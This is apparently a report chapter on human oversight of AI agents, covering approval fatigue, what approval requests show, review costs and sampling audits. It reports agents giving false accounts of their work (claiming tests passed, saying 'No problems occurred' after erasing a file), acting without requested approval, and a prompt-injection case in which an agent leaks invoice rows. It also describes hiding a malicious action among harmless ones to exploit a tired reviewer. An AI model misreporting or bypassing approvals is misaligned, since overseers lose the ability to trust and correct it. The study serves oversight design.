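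Their answers depended heavily on what the assistant proposed. Only 21 per cent let it announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 88 per cent let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since a user might welcome a call they had not thought to request.

Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the proposed actions were out of scope, so there was usually something to find, and the study took about 11 minutes. The actions concerned money, messages and privacy, which most people can judge without training. Given these differences, the gap between 60 and 13.6 per cent suggests that the same person could review one stream of requests well and another poorly. It is weak evidence of which group was more careful.

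Many developers also say there are limits they would not cross. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1 per cent said they would never grant it full administrative control of a computer. They were answering about hypothetical requests, and a tired developer might approve a real one anyway. But when a request names one of these limits, the developer at least has something to recognise.

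The lesson for designers is to interrupt people rarely and with good reason. The simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) suggests that sending a reviewer more requests can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of which are harmful. If a filter automatically approves 900 of the harmless ones, the approver has fewer repetitive requests to get used to, and one request in 50 is harmful instead of one in 500. But the filter has to be accurate, because no approver will see a harmful action that it approves.

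Designers should also be careful about using past answers to predict what a user will allow, as some proposed systems do. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. One developer with three hours to deliver a piece of work said, "I'm not going to read anything." Software that treated this developer's approvals as preferences would keep approving similar actions after the deadline.

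### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents does more serious damage than tiring people, because it erodes the abilities that oversight needs. As they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer." People who delegate their work look for evidence and question assumptions less often, so they get less practice at judging what the agent does. Developers could make this worse if they treat approvals as a sign of good work. They may then train agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and tired people will approve those even more readily.

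One proposed remedy is rotation. An organisation can move people between tasks, or have them do the same task sometimes with an agent and sometimes without one. For example, a security analyst might investigate alerts unaided one day a week. Rotation gives people a rest from approving requests and maintains the skill that Bainbridge feared operators would lose, but it loses some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

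Role separation means the approver should not be someone who benefits from the approval. A developer who wants to go home has a reason to approve the last change of the day without checking it, while a colleague has less at stake. But the colleague may know less about the task, and so be less able to notice when an action doesn't fit it.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend deliberate friction, which makes the approver think before the agent can proceed. An analyst could record whether an alert looks malicious before seeing the agent's verdict, so that the verdict doesn't influence their judgment. At a high-stakes moment, the approver could be required to state what assumption the approval rests on. This is more promising than an extra confirmation button because the approver can't do it by reflex. If every request required such a statement, however, people would soon paste in a stock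 answer, so it is best kept for a few serious decisions.

The strongest objection is that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, but people using an agent must approve actions, often while keeping track of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

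This reply explains why approving an agent's actions is hard, but it doesn't establish that people get worse at it over the years. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim of lasting harm on users' own accounts and on research into other uses of AI, such as an early study of brain activity in people writing essays. Anthropic's results cover a single session, and a night's sleep might undo most of the decline. Experience can also make people warier. One of Salerno's interviewees became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. To test for a lasting decline directly, researchers could plant errors and count how many the same approvers block before and after several months of working with agents.

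Several of the remedies are worth adopting even if the objection is right. Breaks help approvers stay alert whether or not their skills decay, and an approver with no stake in the result is more willing to refuse a request.

### How to tell whether approvals still work

An organisation can check whether its approvers are still making decisions, and much of the evidence will already be in its logs. The easiest thing to measure is the time between a request and its answer. Someone who approves a 300-line change in two seconds has not read it. A long delay proves much less, since the approver may have been studying the change or away from their desk. A quick answer can also be sound if the command is short and familiar.

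The time people take to decide seems to partly reflect how much attention they pay. In the browser study, 47 per cent of users who ignored Chrome's identity warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. That is better than imposing a minimum review time, which approvers could satisfy by waiting.

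Edit and refusal rates are also easy to collect. If an approver corrects the amount in a draft invoice, they must have read at least that line. A refusal shows that the approver is willing to say no, but not that they refused the right action. A falling refusal rate could mean that the agent has improved or that the approver has stopped checking requests.

The organisation can check whether the answers were right by having a second person re-examine a random sample, with more time and the full record. Checking approved actions reveals mistakes that got through, and checking refused ones reveals how often the approver blocked acceptable work. The second reviewer should not see the first decision, because it could anchor their own.

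Hindsight can also distort the result. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of missed cancers range from 10 to 35 per cent, depending partly on whether the person re-reading an old scan knows that cancer appeared later. Re-reviewing a sample is better at finding common mistakes than at ruling out a rare disaster. If one approved action in 1,000 is wrong, there is a 74 per cent chance that a random sample of 300 will contain no errors.

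Planting test requests that should be rejected directly measures how often approvers catch them. The software must block every planted action, even if the approver allows it, so that a mistaken approval does no harm. The breast-screening study is a good model because its test cases had fictitious names and were added so slowly that no radiologist reported recognising one. Adding many more would have made cancers common enough to inflate the radiologists' measured detection rate.

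That restraint makes the detection rate hard to estimate precisely. If approvers stop 18 of 20 planted actions, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. A small team may need months to collect enough results for a useful estimate, or may have to pool its results. The estimate also applies only to errors like the planted ones. An approver who reliably catches a misdirected email may still miss a subtle change to access rights.

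Planting test errors among approval requests is unlikely to keep approvers alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve detection compared with screening each case twice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed tests with a break, a rotation or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could turn it into a performance target. Judging approvers on planted errors gives them a reason to refuse anything that looks like a test.

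A bad result should change how the organisation treats the agent as well as the approver. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of autonomy for agents in banks and similar firms. An agent belongs on the level where a person approves every material action only if the logs show that people take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject its proposals. If they accept everything by reflex, the firm must place the agent one level higher, with agents that handle whole tasks and ask for help only when they are uncertain or meet a defined hazard. If staff approve every step of a loan agent's work without reading it, the agent would then count as working largely on its own, even though it still stops for approval each time.

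## What the approver is shown

Even a rested approver who reads every word can approve a harmful action if the request omits what makes the action harmful. Suppose an agent asks to run "python3 setup.py", a common way to install a program. The command runs the code in setup.py, which may be hundreds of lines long and could delete the user's photographs. The approver sees only the command, so they would give the same answer whatever the file contained.

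*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, ranging from confirmed losses to weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval request was uninformative; some reports involved both.

These counts don't measure how often requests mislead people, because few users publish a report when an approval goes well. They do suggest that unread approvals cause more trouble than unclear requests. The two problems are connected, because a user who learns nothing from the requests has little reason to leave them switched on.

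Showing the whole command does not always help. In another of the study's examples, Codex asks for approval to replace one word in a file. The approver sees a dense line of code that checks whether the file exists, makes the change and searches for the result.

Even an approver who can read the command may not know its effects. Building a program often runs code from the libraries it uses, so if an attacker has tampered with one of them, an ordinary build command could copy the user's login key. Many approvers also look at less than the full request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8 per cent said they check which file a request names and 25.2 per cent said they focus on the command or title, neither of which would reveal what a build script such as setup.py does.

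### The invoice example

A request can also mislead an approver who understands all of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who has an agent reconcile supplier invoices. The agent is allowed to send an outside auditor the totals but nothing more detailed. It reads a vendor's note that contains a prompt injection, follows the hidden instructions, and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. Then it asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

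The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The problem is how the agent made the attachment several steps earlier, which the request doesn't show. The user would have seen the same request if the file had contained only totals, so their approval is a formality as a check on the one limit they set.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because an approver can recognise it only by connecting the action to earlier steps. If the agent had asked to send the file to a stranger, the address alone would have revealed the problem.

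A complete log of the agent's work would contain the missing facts, but the user would have to find the relevant entries and work out how they fit together. The researchers designed a display that does this for the user. It quotes the user's original instruction and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The user can open the log entries behind this statement. The user still decides whether the action breaks the instruction.

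The statement comes from a separate monitoring program, which records what the agent does without relying on the agent's description. When the agent writes a file, the monitor links it to every source the agent used, and to the sources of those sources. So if the agent copies the raw rows into a second file and sends that instead, the second file is still linked to the raw rows.

Such links alone can't show whether the agent copied the raw rows or added them up, because correct totals also come from those rows. To find out, the user still needs to look at the log entry or the attachment.

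### An experiment with four displays

Hossain and colleagues tested this display against three others. They assigned 80 volunteers to the four displays, 20 to each. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, which gave 960 decisions.

| Display | Information shown | Harmful requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
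| Exact action | Full details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | Full details, the user's limits and all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Organised display | The same facts as the log, connected into a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the plain prompt, and organising the same facts was associated with a further fall of 8.3 points.

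Organisation alone may not make the display any better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, the estimated fall in unsafe approvals is 7.9 points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. The evidence that the organised display saves time compared with the log is somewhat stronger, although people still took twice as long with it as with the plain prompt.

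The organised display raised the detection rate from 45 per cent with the plain prompt to 76 per cent, but it also raised the false-block rate from 8 to 14 per cent. If 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and these rates stayed the same, it would stop about three more harmful actions and wrongly block about 58 more acceptable ones. That might be worthwhile for payments but not for calendar entries.

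The rates would probably be different at work. Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, but far fewer are in real work, so approval fatigue could erase much of the benefit.

The organised display did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and the researchers suggest showing the chain step by step.

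Participants always saw correct statements, but a real monitor will make mistakes. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. When part of the record was missing, it flagged 64 per cent of cumulative violations, down from 86 per cent. An approver who relies on an incomplete statement may be worse off than one who knows the request explains little.

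### What a request should contain

The invoice example suggests four things an approver needs to see. One is the user's original limits, preferably in the user's own words. By the time the agent asks to send the file, the user may have forgotten the exact instruction, and the agent may not have followed it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined written instructions that developers leave in their projects for coding agents. Among the 2,053 instructions the researchers could check against the agents' work, average compliance was 59.8 per cent. Agents always followed many of these instructions and never followed others.

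The approval request should show the exact action, including the file, the recipient and any amount of money. These details should come from the software that will carry out the action. For a command like "python3 setup.py", the approver needs at least the contents of the script, and ideally a list of the files it would change.

The action that runs must be exactly the one the person approved. If the agent alters report.csv after the user has checked it, the approval no longer applies to the file the auditor will receive. The software can prevent this by storing a digital fingerprint of the file and the action's other details at the moment of approval. If anything has changed when the action is about to run, the user must approve it again.

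Sometimes an agent acts without sending the approval request its user expects. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking. Its stated reason was that it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. An unwanted draft is easy to delete, but a user who trusted the setting would have taken the lack of a request to mean that nothing had happened. Anthropic may have changed this behaviour since.

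The third element is the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it. "Send 400 invoice rows to someone outside the company" describes what the user is being asked to accept, whereas "send report.csv" only describes an operation. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests also show whether and how the user can undo the action. For example, approving the deletion of a folder is a different decision if a backup exists.

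Finally, the approver needs evidence to check these claims, and the request should show where evidence is missing. A clearer display without good evidence may only make people more confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of presenting the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

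People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that the answer is correct, since an agent can search the right website and still copy the wrong price.

The evidence should therefore be able to reveal the particular mistake that matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced errors. Participants readily noticed errors that made a check visibly fail. When the checks passed despite an error, participants often missed it and were still highly confident. Many had checked the work, but in general ways that could not expose the error. In the invoice example, confirming that report.csv opens correctly would be a general check like these, while looking for individual invoices in it would show whether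 the user's limit was respected.

### Why the agent's summary is weak evidence

If an approval request includes the agent's own account of its work, an error that affected the work may also affect the account, however fluent it is. If the agent wrongly believes that report.csv contains only totals, it will probably tell the approver that. An attacker who can make the agent copy the raw rows may also be able to make it call them a summary.

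*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions, using a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports referred to only about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report contained four claims, so some omission is inevitable. Reports were only slightly less complete when developers later changed the code than when they left it alone, so an approver could not treat an incomplete report as a warning.

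When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than what they had done. Some reports also contained claims that the log did not support. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another said it had created a pull request, but its log showed only that it had inspected existing work.

Asking a second AI model to check the report may not solve the problem. In one study, a model judged claims that simple matching could not settle, and a person then judged 99 of them. The model found support in the log for 66 of the 99, while the person found support for only 36. These were unusually difficult claims, so the figures don't give an error rate for reports in general, but the model clearly accepted too much of what the agents reported.

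Summaries can be just as misleading after something has gone wrong. Zhong and colleagues studied harmful cases and demonstrated attacks. Where they could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent of cases and gave a false account in 11 per cent. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. A summary can still help an approver navigate a long log, but only if each claim links to the action that supports it.

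### Plans, actions and finished work

A developer who doesn't know whether a single command is safe can often still see from a plan that the agent is going to solve the wrong problem. This may help explain why, according to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests.

People may reject some plans only because they prefer another approach, so the gap does not show that they find 13 times as many mistakes in plans as in commands. They may also ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult or unclear, while most commands are routine. A fair comparison would place known errors in both plans and commands and count how many of those errors people caught in each.

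An experiment with flawed plans was less encouraging. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for simulated everyday tasks such as making payments and booking flights. Three of the six plans had flaws. One flawed plan put two transactions into a single step, and the agent carried out only one of them.

The results imply that, among participants who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97 per cent trusted each flawed plan and 81 to 97 per cent trusted each sound one. Their trust barely depended on whether the plan was right. Letting other participants edit the plans improved the worst one but lowered the average quality, because they also spoiled sound plans. Developers reviewing plans for their own projects may do better, since they know more about the task and have more at stake.

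Even a sound plan may not describe what the agent will do. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 attempts by agents to fix software bugs. The standard plan told the agent to find the bug, reproduce it, correct it and test the correction. Nothing enforced the plan, and agents skipped parts of it or changed their order to varying degrees. They deviated less when reminded of the plan every five steps. The standard plan came with the agent software, and the models tested are no longer the most capable, so the results may not apply to plans that newer agents propose themselves.

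In the real coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of their stated steps. This was not necessarily a fault, since an agent that discovers the bug is in a different file ought to change its plan. Developers were no more likely to change the resulting code when an agent had strayed further from its plan.

Approving a plan is therefore best understood as approving a goal and an approach. In the invoice example, the user might have approved a plan to "prepare the summary and send it to the auditor". Either the correct file or the forbidden one would fit that description, so the user would still need to check the attachment before the agent sent it. The agent should also request approval again before changing the recipient or making an unexpected deletion, even if it considers the action part of the plan.

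Checks during a task can also save time, because a mistake is easier to correct before the agent has built on it. In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that asking for confirmation at intermediate points, rather than only at the end, cut completion time by 13.54 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it.

An approver who refuses a request should be able to say whether they are refusing one action ("do not read my password file") or the whole approach ("do not attempt anything that needs my password"). One of Salerno's interviewees rejected several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method complied with the refusals.

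When an agent works on files, people can also review the effects of its actions before they become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The user sees which files the agent has added, changed or deleted, even if it made those changes by running a harmful script with a harmless name. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes but might not have noticed the problem. Holding back changes cannot undo the disclosure of a password, so YoloFS can also stop an agent from reading a sensitive file until the user approves.

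## Why frequent actions cannot each be inspected

Even a clear approval request takes time to read. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the organised display took a median of about 33 seconds to decide. That is quick for a careful judgment, but agents act so often that an approver would not have time to review every action at that pace.

### The time that review takes

Reviewing 10,000 actions at 33 seconds each would take about 92 hours, or more than two full working weeks. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so a typical user would need more than a month of that time just to answer approval requests.

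A sandbox considerably reduces the number of approval requests. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative snapshot of Codex's work inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user, and reviewing them at 33 seconds each would take about 6.6 hours. The share of actions that need approval varies with the work and with how strictly the sandbox confines the agent.

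These totals are rough because the volunteers judged requests about email, documents and purchasing, whereas a developer might recognise a familiar command in two seconds or need ten minutes to review a long code change. Occasional slow decisions push the average above the median, so the real total could well be higher. With the plain prompt, people decided faster, in about 16 seconds, which would cut the 92 hours to 45, but they approved more than half of the harmful requests.

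Several agents can work at the same time, but one person has to review their requests one after another. If five agents each took 10,000 actions, reviewing all of them would take about 460 hours, and reviewing only the actions outside the sandbox would take about 33 hours.

The requests may also arrive faster than one person can answer them. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code typically works for around 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Suppose each agent works for 45 seconds, requests one approval and waits for the answer. A reviewer who needs 33 seconds per request can keep up with two agents but not with three. With ten agents, the reviewer would work without a pause, and each agent would still spend 86 per cent of its time waiting. An agent can take many actions in 45 seconds, so approving every action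 would overwhelm the reviewer with even fewer agents.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, lists reviewer overload among the ways that systems of several agents can fail. An employer could hire more reviewers, but if every two agents need a full-time reviewer, the agents may not save much labour.

### When a review is worth its cost

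Since nobody can review everything, an organisation has to decide which actions deserve a person's time. A review is worth doing if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its expected cost:

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × B

On the left, p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the reviewer's detection rate and H is the harm the action would do if it ran. On the right, c is the resources the review uses, mainly the reviewer's time. The other term is the expected loss from blocking an acceptable action, which is the chance that the action is acceptable (1 − p) multiplied by the false-block rate f and the loss B from a wrong block.

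The table compares an agent editing a file whose earlier version is easy to restore with an agent permanently deleting customer records that have no backup. The detection and false-block rates come from the organised display, and a reviewer's time is assumed to cost $60 an hour. The other figures are invented to show how the rule works.

| | Reversible file edit | Irreversible deletion |
|---|---|---|
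| Chance of harm (p) | 1% | 1% |
| Detection rate (d) | 76% | 76% |
| Harm (H) | $5 | $20,000 |
| Cost of review (c) | $0.55 | $0.55 |
| False-block rate (f) | 14% | 14% |
| Cost of a wrong block (B) | $2 | $10 |
| **Expected harm prevented** | **$0.04** | **$152** |
| **Expected total cost** | **$0.83** | **$1.94** |

Reviewing the file edit costs more than 20 times what it saves. It would cost more than it saves even if the reviewer worked for free, because wrongly blocked edits alone would cost about 28 cents per review. With these figures, the review would pay for itself only if about one edit in five were harmful. Reviewing the deletion is worthwhile even if only one deletion in 7,800 is harmful.

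A review can be worth its cost and still leave too much risk. Here, review reduces the expected loss from each deletion from $200 to $48. If a backup cut the harm of a mistaken deletion to $50, the expected loss would fall to 50 cents without any review.

The hardest figures to estimate are p and H. An attacker can suddenly make a previously safe kind of action dangerous, so past error rates may be a poor guide to p. A company that counts only its own losses will set H too low, because it leaves out the harm to customers whose records it deletes.

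Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to review them all. In a sample of nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build on its models, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones, which a person could review in about 44 minutes. But Claude classified these actions, and it could not always tell real ones from simulations. Software would also have to recognise the 80 before they ran, which is difficult because an ordinary-looking web request can leak a password.

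### A reviewer who tires

The cost-benefit rule treats the detection rate as fixed. If approval fatigue lowers it, each additional request makes the reviewer less likely to catch the next harmful action. The simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* gives the reviewer's reliability r after ℓ requests as:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of requests they can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, to 60 per cent at the 45th and a minimum of 20 per cent at the 65th.

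The simulation applies this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many chosen because they are hard to judge. Fixed rules or an AI model give each action a risk score. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the simulated reviewer sees the rest. Raising the threshold lets more dangerous actions run without review, while lowering it tires the reviewer.

With a capacity of 25, the safest policy was to ask about 64 per cent of the actions, which let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 per cent when asking about every action. Asking about every action was also worse than asking selectively at capacities of 10 and 50.

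This result depends on reviewer fatigue. In a separate calculation without fatigue, where letting a forbidden action run is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to ask about almost everything.

The same formula can show how an attacker might exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the system asks for approval of 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. If it asks for approval of 26 per cent, the reviewer begins to tire only after about 100 harmless actions.

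None of these results measures human fatigue. The shape of the curve is an assumption, and a reviewer who steadily tires will inevitably do worse if the requests continue for long enough. In the formula, a fresh reviewer is also perfect and a tired one never recovers, although in Mackworth's experiments a half-hour break could restore attention. About two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The model provides a plausible case for asking selectively, but its 64 per cent figure does not show how often a real system should ask.

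The risk labels are also open to dispute. The author alone decided which actions were dangerous. When three AI personas labelled the same actions, the cautious one considered 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. The three personas' agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. People might agree more or less than these personas did. But some labels, such as whether installing a new software package is dangerous, depend partly on how much risk an organisation will accept. Different labels could have led to a different best threshold.

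Asking for approval less often does not guarantee better decisions. In Yan's experiment, one group set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the share of actions that went too far and were stopped was about 20 percentage points lower in this group than among people who reviewed every action. The rules also did not reliably save time, counting the time spent setting them.

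The rules let few of these actions through. Participants usually chose to have the assistant ask them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The experiment does not refute the capacity model, because a session of 18 actions may have been too short for fatigue to matter much. But it suggests that people need a better reason to refuse, as well as fewer requests.

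### Checking at chosen points

Instead of approving every action, users can check an agent's work at a few well-chosen points. To find out where those points should be, *When Should Users Check?* began by observing eight people who used agents for tasks such as planning a trip and editing images. When the final result was wrong, they typically reviewed the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

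Checking only at the end can mean a long search for the mistake and a lot of repeated work. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 90 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils what follows, it will complete the whole task correctly 35 per cent of the time. Checking every step avoids this problem but wastes time on steps that were fine. One participant said they would rather do the task themselves.

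One mathematical model finds the set of checks that gives the lowest expected total time for a task. It works backwards from the end of the task, using the chance that the agent gets each step right and the time needed to confirm a result, inspect a step or redo a step. More reliable agents need fewer checks.

The researchers tested the model's checks with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The checks cut the average time per task by 13.54 per cent, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds. Participants spent more time confirming results but less time searching for errors and waiting for the agent to repeat its work.

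The extra checks saved time mostly by catching early mistakes. They cut the time taken by about 29 per cent when the agent went wrong near the beginning, but by only about 2 per cent when the error came in the middle, and they added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Someone who can check only once before the end is therefore likely to save the most time by checking early, because the agent will have built the least on any mistake by then.

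The experiment compared these checks with a single check at the end, so it did not directly test whether they work better than approving every step. Participants also had good reason to stay alert, since six of their seven tasks contained an error. The researchers set the error rates, but a designer working with a real agent would have to estimate them.

The model also measures only time and assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step. If an agent sends a confidential file at step three, a check at step four comes too late to prevent the leak. The researchers suggest requiring a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent seems.

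### Watching and interrupting

A person can also let an agent work and interrupt it if something goes wrong. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, collected before auto mode became the default, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

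Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The data are compatible with that interpretation, but they don't show how closely anyone was watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

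The increase in interruptions has other possible explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users also have less need to interrupt, since the settings at the time made the agent stop for their approval. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience, and the heaviest users may have worked differently from the start. The analysis covered users who had joined within the previous five months, so those with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

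The fatigue and deadline pressure that Salerno and colleagues describe could also lead someone to turn on automatic approval, so using it doesn't necessarily mean that they trust the agent.

Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by the user's reason for interrupting. In the largest group, 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many interruptions therefore improved the work or saved time, but the data do not show how many harmful actions users failed to stop.

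People lose focus when they watch an agent work, as they do in any task that requires vigilance, and longer runs make this worse. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one in 1,000 Claude Code turns exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Few people will watch a scrolling list of commands closely for that long.

An agent can reduce the need for constant watching by stopping when it is uncertain. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often as it does on the simplest tasks. But Anthropic notes that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. An agent that stops only when it is uncertain will not ask about a wrong assumption it is confident in.

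A person also notices problems sooner when they have a specific sign to look for. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe their fieldwork in a computational biology lab that tests how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to work out from video data when a fruit fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher first checked a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines did not rise and fall in turn, the analysis had already gone wrong.

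Some errors leave no visible sign. Of two programming languages used in science, Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one. An agent that overlooks this difference can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the resulting plot will still look plausible.

### Auditing finished work

An audit examines an agent's work after the agent has finished, so the review doesn't delay it. It can reveal mistakes that don't show in the result. In another of the lab's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group. Its answers fell within the range the scientists had set, so they would have passed a check of the output alone.

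When the team examined the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. The answer was close only because that fly happened to move at about the average speed. Using a different fly could have produced a badly wrong result.

Audits of this kind take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five agents, had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading it would take about half an hour, probably longer than looking up the answer.

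Passi and Singh recommend that software let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. An auditor could then start with the most important figure instead of reading the whole log.

Users can prevent some errors by specifying the method in advance, such as by telling the agent to calculate an average for each fly. But they would have to foresee each shortcut the agent might take. The scientists debated how much detail to provide, partly because writing very detailed instructions can mean doing much of the agent's work.

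### How many actions to check

An organisation that cannot audit everything can check a random sample. If a share e of the actions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen actions are all sound is (1 − e)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error, the organisation must bring that figure down to 5 per cent or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If 1 per cent of actions are wrong, the sample must contain 299 actions, which would take about 2.8 hours to check at 33 seconds each. If 0.1 per cent are wrong, it must contain 2,995, which would take about 28 hours. These sample sizes are almost the same for an agent that has taken 100,000 actions as for one that has taken ten million, so sampling is especially useful for very frequent actions.

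The formula assumes that the checker notices every error. A checker who notices 76 per cent of them would need a sample of 393 instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding one.

The sample must also include enough context for a reviewer to see errors. In the invoice example, a reviewer who saw only the request to send report.csv would find nothing wrong, however many such requests they checked. To catch violations that build up over several steps, the organisation should randomly sample whole tasks and examine each from beginning to end. Each review takes longer, so the sample will probably have to be smaller. A new model or new tools can change the error rate, so old samples may be a poor guide to how often an updated agent makes errors.

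Sampling works best for frequent actions that someone can still reverse. Suppose an agent files 10,000 emails and puts 100 in the wrong folder. A random sample of 299 would contain about three of these mistakes. If all three came from the same supplier, the user could search for that supplier's other messages, correct the rule and move what could be dozens of misfiled emails. The delay would do little harm. An organisation can use the same method to check closed security alerts, although a missed intrusion may do damage before anyone looks.

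Sampling offers very little protection against rare and catastrophic actions. If one of 10,000 actions erased a company's only copy of its customer records, a sample of 299 would have about a 3 per cent chance of including it, and the records would already be gone. If such an action occurred once in 100,000 actions, the organisation would need to check almost 300,000, which would take about 2,760 hours, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

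Even if a sample of 299 actions contains no errors, the error rate could still be almost 1 per cent. That might be acceptable for filing emails but not for deleting databases. An organisation has to stop catastrophic actions before they happen, either by reviewing each one or by denying the agent the access needed to take them.

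## Email: drafting, sending and managing a mailbox

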